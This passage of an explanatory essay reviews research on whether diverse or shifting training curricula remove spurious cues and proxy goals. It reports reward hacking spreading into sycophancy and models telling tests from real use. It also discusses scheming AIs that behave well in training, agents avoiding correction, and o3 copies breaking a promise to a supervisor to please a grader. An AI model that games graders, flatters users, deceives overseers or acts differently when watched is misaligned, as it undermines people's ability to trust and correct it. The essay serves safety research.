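The mouse's case is different because the cheese always marks the reward, so a conditional corner rule can earn as much as going to the cheese, but not more. Suppose every maze with the cheese in the corner has brick walls and every other maze has wooden ones. A mouse that goes to the corner between brick walls and to the cheese between wooden ones collects every reward, so there are no errors for training to correct or regret for a curriculum to detect. If the mouse learned the corner rule early, as networks often do with easy cues, only a brick maze with the cheese elsewhere would give it a reason to unlearn the rule.

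### Inferring the environment from context

Real images rarely have a border that identifies their source, but a model can infer the type of environment from several images taken in it. In the coloured-digit example, it can do this without labels, because shape and colour point to the same label in 70% of ordinary images and 30% of reversed ones. By checking whether shape and colour usually match across 25 unlabelled images, a model can identify the environment correctly about 98% of the time. It can then classify the next image with about 89% accuracy.

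In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) built a training method, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), around this idea. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of images, with each sequence from a single environment. The network predicted each image's label from that image and the ones before it, without seeing the earlier labels. ICRM is still ERM, but the input includes clues about the environment.

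"Context is Environment" proves that the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as the pooled ERM predictor when there are no earlier images. As the sequence gets longer, its loss approaches that of a predictor that knows the environment, provided the images contain enough information to identify what matters about the environment. The ideal ICRM predictor therefore eventually has lower loss than the pooled one whenever knowing the environment would improve predictions.

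The table shows average percentage accuracy in new environments. The last column is for a version trained on sequences that mixed images from all environments.

| Collection | What differs between environments | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 images | Mixed sequences, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Who wrote the characters | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 81.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 92.6 |
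| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue images | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Type of image corruption | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

On FEMNIST, the network needed both context and separate environments in training to get its full advantage, which suggests that it had learned to adapt to a writer's handwriting. With 25 images of context, ICRM's accuracy for the writer it did worst on rose from 59.8% to 69.3%. The effect on Rotated MNIST was similar but smaller.

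The hospital and corruption results need another explanation, because ICRM did about as well there without context and with mixed sequences. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on sequences gave the network better features for single images. The type of network doesn't explain the gain, since the same transformer trained without context scored only 50.1% on Camelyon17 and 29.7% on Tiny ImageNet-C.

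None of these collections contains a cue known to reverse, so the experiments show that a network can use its surroundings to adapt, but not what it would do with a harmful cue. Gupta and colleagues warn that such a network might adapt by relying on spurious correlations that predict well in certain environments.

Context can also help a model weight the invariant feature correctly. In one of their examples, the target depends on one input and on the environment's average value of a second input. If the two inputs are correlated, ERM trained on them alone estimates the wrong coefficient for the first, and its predictions can fail badly in a new environment. Adding the environment averages as inputs lets the same fitting procedure recover the right coefficient. Knowing the environment is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when the signs that identify an environment no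 longer predict how the cue behaves.

### What changes when only the last layer changes

A model that doesn't adapt to its environment can still encode a cue that has little effect on its answers. The Waterbirds networks still encoded such a cue after Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the networks' last layer. Retraining the last layer also helped on three other data sets. The table gives percent accuracy before and after retraining.

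| Data set | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually helps. Refitting the last layer to the original data would presumably restore the model's reliance on the cue.

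Networks can learn the intended feature even when training never requires it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every picture. It classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly when bird and background conflicted, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Pretraining probably explains some of this result, since ImageNet includes pictures of birds.

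They therefore ran another test without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture below, similar to Shah and colleagues' stacked images. When the digit always matched the label in training, networks scored 0% on images where the two halves conflicted. But a simple classifier could accurately identify the lower half from the network's last features when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a car or truck, the classifier did well only if the digit hadn't matched the label in some training images. A network can thus rely on the digit alone and still encode the other half, unless that half is much harder to learn and the network never needs it to predict the label during training.

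Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked the same question about the DomainBed datasets. They trained networks by ERM, froze the features and refitted the last layer on labelled data that included images from the held-out environment. Accuracy was roughly 10–15% higher than with the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a network trained end to end on the same data. Refitting the last layer on features that had only been pretrained did not reliably work as well, so ERM training must have contributed to the result.

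A developer wouldn't normally have labelled pictures from the new environment, but using frozen features also changed how the methods compared without them. In DomainBed, where IRM trained the whole network, it did clearly worse than ERM on DomainNet. When Rosenfeld and colleagues trained only a last layer on frozen ERM features, IRM averaged 42.0% and ERM 40.1%. So at least some of IRM's poor result may come from the difficulty of training a whole network with its penalty. As before, these collections provide little evidence about cues that reverse.

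Retraining only the last layer is a limited remedy. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, and it classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures without informative textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, the method can improve the worst group's accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to spurious cues.

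Bell and colleagues point out that, in published results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. By their measure, cues are not the main difficulty in NICO++, so reducing reliance on cues would help little there.

### Correction in one setting

Language models read a long context before every answer, which gives them many ways to tell one kind of task from another. In a prominent example reported in 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit the rewards in its coding tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the result as a model that cares about such exploits when coding but behaves as intended in chat. The bad behaviour also appeared in agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools over many steps, and it persisted there after the researchers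 trained the model further on human feedback.

This result shows that a correction in one setting can fail to carry over to another. It is compatible with a weaker form of the invariance argument, because feedback on chats contains few examples that would correct an agent's behaviour with tools. We can't tell from this result what would have happened if the later training had included many agentic tasks where the exploits failed.

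In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the same pattern under more controlled conditions. They fine-tuned models on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to a set of general questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, it sometimes gave such answers, for instance in 8.7% of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to give poisonous recipes only for fish dishes, and this dependence on fish carried over to conversations unrelated to recipes.

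In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave bad answers to the general questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the questions came with an instruction to format answers like code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% flawed code. Diluting the flawed code thus greatly reduced bad answers in ordinary conversations but had little effect in conversations that resembled the flawed code.

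Correcting the model afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o only on flawed code, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The rate of bad answers in the code format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format. The original model gave none. So correcting a model in a different setting can greatly reduce a cue's effect without removing it completely.

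These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written itself, under an instruction to answer falsely. When later given the same instruction, the model gave bad answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. With similar instructions that did not ask for falsehoods, the model trained on its own answers gave no bad ones. Training on its own answers narrowed the condition that triggered bad answers but did not remove it, and the benefit varied between models.

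Behaviour learned in one setting can spread to others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks also raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming on coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. How far a behaviour spreads therefore has to be measured for each model and training set.

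### Wording, formats and tools

Developers train language models on many data sets in turn, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues argue in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) that models learn to use accidental features of those sets, such as formal vocabulary or a certain style of question, as signals for when to apply the behaviour. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

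They built an automated search for such failures and found them in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. To check that the failures were not flukes, they reworded each top prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. Failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent and fell only slightly with rewording. Because the search looked for prompts that cause failures, these rates don't measure how often users encounter such failures.

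Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data, and traced failures to patterns in the supervised data. Those patterns still affected the model after reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence that later training can leave a cue in use, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do if its tasks were designed to break the link between wording and behaviour.

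Developers have started to vary one such feature on purpose, the *harness*, which is the software that supplies an agent's tools, instructions and record of earlier steps. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in a single harness often learns to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. If the format for calling tools changes, for example, more of its calls fail because the software can't read them.

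Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much training in varied harnesses helps. They wrote three versions of each of five harness components, such as the tool interface and the system prompt, which gave 243 possible harnesses. They trained one model in a single harness and another in 18, chosen so that every pair of component versions appeared equally often. The table shows a 30-billion-parameter model's scores on office-style computer tasks. Claude Code is a commercial harness that is not one of the 243.

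| Reinforcement learning in | Original harness | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | – | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training on varied harnesses nearly closed the performance gap between familiar and unseen harnesses, and barely reduced performance in the original one. If the model had learned a separate routine for each of the 18 harnesses, it should have done worse in new ones. But the unseen harnesses were new combinations of familiar parts, so a model could handle them by learning a separate habit for each part. The benefit of variety shrank from 10.5 points to 3.6 in Claude Code, which is a harder test because its parts were new.

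The choice of harnesses mattered as well as their number. On the same tasks, a smaller model scored 47.9% in unseen harnesses after training on a random set of 18, compared with 52.8% after training on the balanced set. It also did worse when trained on all 243 with the same budget than when trained on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses.

Bai and colleagues measured agents' competence at completing tasks, so their scores would not reveal an agent that worked equally well in every harness but pursued different aims in different ones. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tests more specifically what prompts an agent to act. During reinforcement learning, it adds tags to the questions, such as "[REFERENCE]", which might suggest looking up a source. The tags carry no information about whether the agent needs a tool, so an agent that uses a tool because of a tag has learned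 to respond to an irrelevant cue.

### Signs of testing

A sign that the model is being tested can work like the border around a coloured digit. If every training episode contains such a sign, training cannot distinguish behaviour that depends on it from behaviour that does not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a probe could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at the best layer gave the test prompt the higher score more than 70% of the time.

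*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of whether models act on the difference between tests and real use. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that stating that they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability to recognise a test varies independently of their ability to act on that recognition. But Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, and when they changed its internal activity, it behaved in a test as it did with real users, so that model was using its representation of the difference.

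What a model has already learned seems to affect whether reinforcement learning strengthens such a dependence. In *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026), training only on monitored episodes widened the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour in a model first given certain traits, but mostly had no such effect on a control model.

### Training that removes the use of a cue

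Reinforcement learning can also make a model stop using a cue. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) trained models to rate the quality of images as people would, and added one of four cues to the input. The cue was correlated with the human rating in one version of the training and independent of it in the other.

Models trained with a predictive cue ranked images more accurately when the cue still predicted the rating in the test, by 0.026 to 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When the cue was reversed, each did worse than its counterpart from independent training. The starting model was already somewhat sensitive to such cues. Independent training reduced the effect of changing the cue to less than 0.01 rating points, while training with a predictive cue increased it to more than 1.3.

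A model can use a cue less without having learned when to trust it. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that one family of methods made models follow cues less without making them more selective about which cues to follow. Several of its tests for whether models would go back to following the trained cue were inconclusive.

The image-rating result is stronger evidence for premise 3, because the model lost a sensitivity it had before training. The conditions were also the most favourable for removing a cue. The cue was unrelated to the rating across the whole training set, and the design included nothing to identify a group of images where the cue was informative. This matches the case of the coloured digits without borders, where using colour does not improve prediction.

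## What does this imply for the goals of agents trained on shifting curricula?

A shifting curriculum can remove an agent's proxy goal if the goal loses reward in levels where the agent could have done better. Some writers expect a much broader effect, arguing that a goal that earns reward everywhere has an advantage over goals that earn it only in some environments, and that every new environment adds to this advantage.

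### The case for one general goal

Thane Ruthenis's post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* makes the boldest version of this argument. In a simple environment, an agent can do well with fixed habits, much as a calculator does arithmetic without having a goal. But if training moves the agent between many complicated environments, some entirely new to it, its habits together amount to a proxy for reward. Ruthenis expects this proxy to diverge from the reward in at least one environment, where training will then correct the agent. Only an agent that pursues the reward criterion itself needs no further correction.

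Ruthenis adds that training would also remove the agent's other goals. Some environments provide barely enough resources to succeed, so spending any of them on another goal reduces reward, and training corrects the most distracting goals most strongly. The result would be a wrapper-mind, a term the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) introduced in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* for an agent with a single fixed goal. Such an agent could be dangerous if its goal were even slightly wrong, so the argument supports optimism only about how precisely training can specify a goal.

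Ruthenis uses "the reward criterion" to mean the natural goal behind the rewards, such as winning a race, rather than the reward signal itself. In Ruthenis's example, a maze-running mouse with ideal training would come to pursue cheese rather than the things that usually lead to it. With enough variety in its training, it would even work out what counts as cheese in a maze with alien cheese and non-Euclidean geometry. Ruthenis doesn't expect real training to reach this ideal, only to produce proxies that get closer to it as the environments become more diverse.

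Alex Mallen gives a more cautious version in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). In this model, a motivation gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. If an agent has no suitable habit for a new environment but can work out what would earn reward, training strengthens whatever general motivation led it to do so. With ten equally common kinds of maze, a habit that works in one kind is strengthened in a tenth of the mazes, while a general motivation can be strengthened in all of them. Mallen compares this to language models, which learn general patterns of text because those patterns help with more documents than memorised passages do.

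Mallen also explains how the argument could fail. A patchwork of motivations, each active in its own context, can earn as much reward as one general goal. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, such as one model that grades answers and one set of tests for code, the agent may need only one motivation for each. Ten thousand coding tasks with the same kind of test would then add little useful diversity. A patchwork is also faster, because an agent can follow a habit without first reasoning about how it serves a larger goal.

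### A critical number of environments

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the advantage of general motivations into equations. Its general pattern is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about how to get reward and acts on the result. The alternative is a local skill that earns reward in one environment without any reasoning about reward. The *propensity* $p$ is the probability that the model seeks reward in a given attempt. If reward-seeking attempts earn $s_g$ on average and other attempts earn $s_l$, the expected reward is

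$$p\,s_g+(1-p)\,s_l.$$

Following the gradient of this quantity changes the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(s_g-s_l).$$

Reward-seeking becomes more common only while it gets more reward than the local skill, and it spreads very slowly if it starts out rare. Meanwhile, the model practises the local skill in almost every attempt, so that skill may come to get as much reward before reward-seeking has spread.

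The outcome also depends on *learnability*, how fast a skill improves with practice, and *transfer*, how much an improvement in one environment carries over to another. If a change carries over to every other environment at a rate $c$, training on $N$ similar environments speeds it up by a factor of $1+(N-1)c$. Adding environments therefore most speeds up the changes that transfer best. The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. In the model, it is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

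Suppose, as a simplification, that reward-seeking earns 90% of the possible reward and never improves, while the local skill starts at 50% and can reach 100%. The model learns both at the same basic rate, but reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments and the local skill doesn't transfer at all. Reward-seeking then takes over with roughly 60 environments if the model initially seeks reward in 1% of its attempts, and with roughly 570 if it initially does so in 0.1%.

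This result depends heavily on the difference in transfer. If the local skill also transferred perfectly, extra environments would speed up both equally, so their number would not affect which one took over. If the local skill transferred a tenth as well as reward-seeking, extra environments could improve reward-seeking's relative speed by a factor of ten at most. Reward-seeking would then never take over if it began in less than about 6% of attempts, however many environments there were.

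The main example in *Physics of RL* favours reward-seeking by assuming that it transfers well and that local skills hardly transfer at all. The model also assumes that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at one doesn't help with the other. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity gave the same qualitative result, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills. The environments all train in parallel. The post says a curriculum of increasing difficulty seems to lead to the same conclusions, but it doesn't show those results. It proposes measuring skill and transfer in language models to test whether the equations describe real training.

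Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* stresses a different factor, the strategies a model happens to explore first. A strategy with an early lead gets more practice, so two models trained on the same rewards can end up with different solutions.

For the mouse, "find the cheese" could be the general pattern. But "go to the corner" works in 95 mazes out of 100, so it is not a local skill in the sense these equations require, and diversity that eliminates habits specific to one kind of maze would barely affect it. The equations do not favour the intended goal over an unintended one that transfers equally well.

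### What counts as diverse enough

In the discussion under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Ruthenis's main critic objects that the argument risks being circular. If an agent trained on many environments ends up pursuing something other than the reward criterion, a defender can always reply that the environments were not diverse enough. The claim is then true by definition, because it covers only training hard enough to produce an agent that pursues the criterion, and it can't be used to predict which goal an agent will learn.

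Ruthenis responded with a definition that doesn't mention the outcome. Training is sufficiently diverse if the agent can't store a habit for every situation and has to work out new ones as it goes. Ruthenis suggests using unfamiliar scenarios or environments that change during an episode, which resembles a shifting curriculum. The agent would need an internal mechanism for generating habits, and training would improve it only when the agent used it to earn reward. Ruthenis therefore expects the mechanism to end up serving a close correlate of the reward criterion.

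The critic accepts that such a mechanism would develop but not that it would come with a goal. A method for solving problems can take any subgoal as its input. An agent that learns to build a fast boat to win a race also gets better at building boats for other purposes. Ruthenis replies that training would still strengthen the agent's habit of using the method for races, since using it for anything else earns no reward.

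They also disagree about an agent that wins a game it has never seen. Ruthenis thinks it must work out what to do from some general idea of winning. The critic thinks a collection of learned associations could be enough. If the players carry guns and wear red or blue, the agent can try shooting the other team, as it did in earlier games. If the new game instead rewards standing still for 30 seconds, even an agent with a general goal of winning would have to discover this by trial and error. The critic cites animals as an example of agents that succeed without such a general goal. Animals seek food, rest and mates, which all promote reproductive fitness, but an animal that learned it could clone itself would feel no urge to do so.

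Much of the rest of the exchange concerns exploration. Training can correct only what an agent does. In the racing game CoastRunners, a boat can earn points by circling in a lagoon, and the more it circles, the less often it reaches the finish line, where it would earn a different reward. Another commenter imagines a reward function that gives a high reward for taking drugs. An agent that never tries them will never receive that reward, so training won't move it towards taking them. Guaranteeing convergence on the reward criterion would require far more than training in many environments. The agent would have to try every rewarding course of action repeatedly.

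Ruthenis concedes that the original argument neglected exploration, but replies that an agent capable of inventing new strategies would have to be curious. Ruthenis also changes the boat example so that only winning the race earns reward. If the boat circled before winning, training would reinforce the circling too, but the boat would win more often when it circled less, so the circling should shrink until it disappears. The critic agrees in theory but answers that real training never fully converges.

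The critic's remaining objection is that extra information about the reward can change what an agent believes without changing what it aims for. An agent could know the exact code of the reward function and use that knowledge only to avoid being changed by training. Ruthenis answers that such an agent would have to behave like one with the intended goal in every training situation, and that more diverse training leaves fewer situations where it could behave differently. But the remaining situations may be the important ones, and agents that behave the same way in training can behave in many different ways outside it.

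By the end of the discussion, Ruthenis was defending the narrower claim that if agents learn only from rewards at the end of an episode, either their aims will move closer to a correlate of the intended goal or their abilities will stop growing. Ruthenis also said that a major rethink would be needed if it turned out that models can easily learn, within an episode, to get better at things that earn no reward.

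### Can developers vary training enough?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is a report on whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. In the part titled *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm), Carlsmith sees a chance for developers to intervene early, before a model understands that it is in training. Such a model will openly pursue a proxy goal whenever it can, so developers can build episodes that penalise it for seeking power, for example.

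Carlsmith thinks the most important obstacle is that this training may not be diverse or thorough enough. Developers would have to think of all the proxies that correlate well with reward, which may be too difficult without tools for inspecting the model's internals. They also may not know when the model comes to understand its situation. A model that has already learned from a large amount of text may be close to that point when reinforcement learning begins, and its goals could still change afterwards as it reflects on what it wants.

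A shifting curriculum would therefore have to cover the right situations early enough, because a level that exposes a proxy goal is most useful while the agent still acts on that goal openly.

### What the evidence does to each premise

A curriculum designer has most control over whether each local cue fails in at least one level, and a level editor that can move the cheese creates the missing failures itself. But combinations of cues also have to fail, and neither using many levels nor changing them over time guarantees that.

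Training corrects failing cues less reliably than Ruthenis's argument needs, because a cue can fail in some environments and still increase average reward. The mouse doesn't need the corner rule once it can find the cheese, but even then training may not correct the rule, either because following it loses too little reward or because the mouse never tries the path to the cheese. Regret-based curricula that measured regret well corrected the rule using far fewer mazes with the cheese away from the corner than a fixed mixture needed.

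These results support curricula that respond to an agent's failures, but not all shifting curricula. Long stages let the agent adapt to each environment in turn, and new tasks may never penalise an old goal.

The evidence is most divided on whether correction removes a cue or just adds an exception. Image classifiers memorised counterexamples and language models behaved badly only on familiar-looking prompts, but the image-rating models lost most of their sensitivity to an uninformative cue. An exception is easiest to learn when something in the input shows where the old behaviour is still rewarded. Visible differences between the stages of a curriculum can show this, so mixing the stages' surface features should make exceptions harder to learn.

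Even after successful correction, an agent may still rely on features other than the constant one, and there may be several constant features. In the experiments by Brown and Young, a target's colour and shape were equally constant within a training stage, but shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour, and a cross shape had the strongest influence of all. The rewards did not account for this preference, so it must have come from how the network learns.

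The agents also pursued a wider range of objects when there was a larger number of distinct features across their training targets. Variety therefore seems to have added goals rather than reduced them to a common core, although the agents had little reason to drop their earlier values in the later mazes.

The step from a constant feature to a goal has the least direct evidence. The mice trained with regret-based curricula went to the cheese in test mazes that separated it from the corner. This rules out the corner as their main goal, but not other goals that would also lead them to the cheese. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up to Mallen's essay, describes different goals that can produce the same behavior in training. One agent might seek reward for the whole episode, and another might seek only the reward that follows its current action. If the only reward comes at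 the end of the episode, the two behave identically. An agent whose goal is to be deployed might also behave the same way in training, but it could give up reward if that would help it stay in use.

### How goals differ from visual cues

Most of the evidence on cues comes from classifiers, and goals might respond better to diverse training than visual cues do. A green pasture helps to identify cows but not to read an X-ray, whereas "do what the instructions ask" applies to thousands of tasks, so feedback on one task could strengthen or weaken that motivation in all of them. The argument in *Physics of RL* depends on this kind of high transfer. There is some evidence that behaviour spreads this way, since training models to game coding tasks also made them more sycophantic. But that example also shows that diversity can strengthen an unwanted motivation that earns reward in many tasks.

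Ruthenis points out another difference between agents and classifiers. A slightly wrong goal loses an agent more reward as the agent becomes more capable. In Carlsmith's example, an agent is rewarded for collecting gold coins but learns to collect round gold things. A clumsy agent that rarely finds anything loses little by this mistake, but a skilled one might spend much of the episode collecting gold buttons, so the training pressure to correct it is stronger. A classifier that relies on pasture doesn't pursue pasture more effectively as it improves, so its reliance on that cue doesn't become more harmful in the same way.

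Skill can also protect a goal from correction, because an agent, unlike a classifier, can learn to avoid some of the situations it would be trained on. The critic in the comments on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* notes that an agent can match its aims to its rewards by changing either its aims or the situations it gets into. An agent that learns to avoid rooms with gold buttons stops making the mistakes that training would correct, but it still values the buttons.

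Agents also have more ways to tell environments apart than classifiers do, so an agent can learn one goal for coding and another for conversation without losing reward in either. Ruthenis's argument assumes that memory is too limited to hold many separate goals like these. That is plausible if an agent needs a different habit for every maze, but much less plausible for a large language model that needs only one motivation for each of a few kinds of reward.

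Whether an agent learns a general motivation or a patchwork of narrower ones probably depends on how the curriculum gives reward. If many tasks measure success differently and share few superficial cues, a general motivation has an advantage. If the tasks fall into recognisable groups with one grading method each, a patchwork can earn the same reward, and the agent may have learned it before the curriculum offers anything better.

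### The correlate that never fails

Every reinforcement-learning environment has a *grader*, a process that assigns the reward. A model can learn to work out what the grader rewards and act accordingly, a strategy that works in every environment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why broader training may not remove this habit. Developers usually correct a model that has learned a proxy by adding situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. But a model that predicts the grader correctly earns high reward in those situations too. If the grader makes a mistake, training favours that model over one that does what the developers intended.

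They tested for the habit in saved copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other version's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave both versions a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

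A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the rates were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in neutral matters, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run.

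This is some evidence that training can move a model towards something constant across its environments, as the invariance argument predicts, but here the constant was the grader's approval, not the developers' intention. The evidence compares earlier and later stages of one run, so it can't separate the effect of more environments from that of more training. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to the situations they tested, because a model might reason about graders in coding tasks and follow other motivations in conversation. A curriculum based on regret would not solve the problem, because it measures regret with the same grader. It would find levels where the model fails to satisfy the grader and train the model to satisfy it there.
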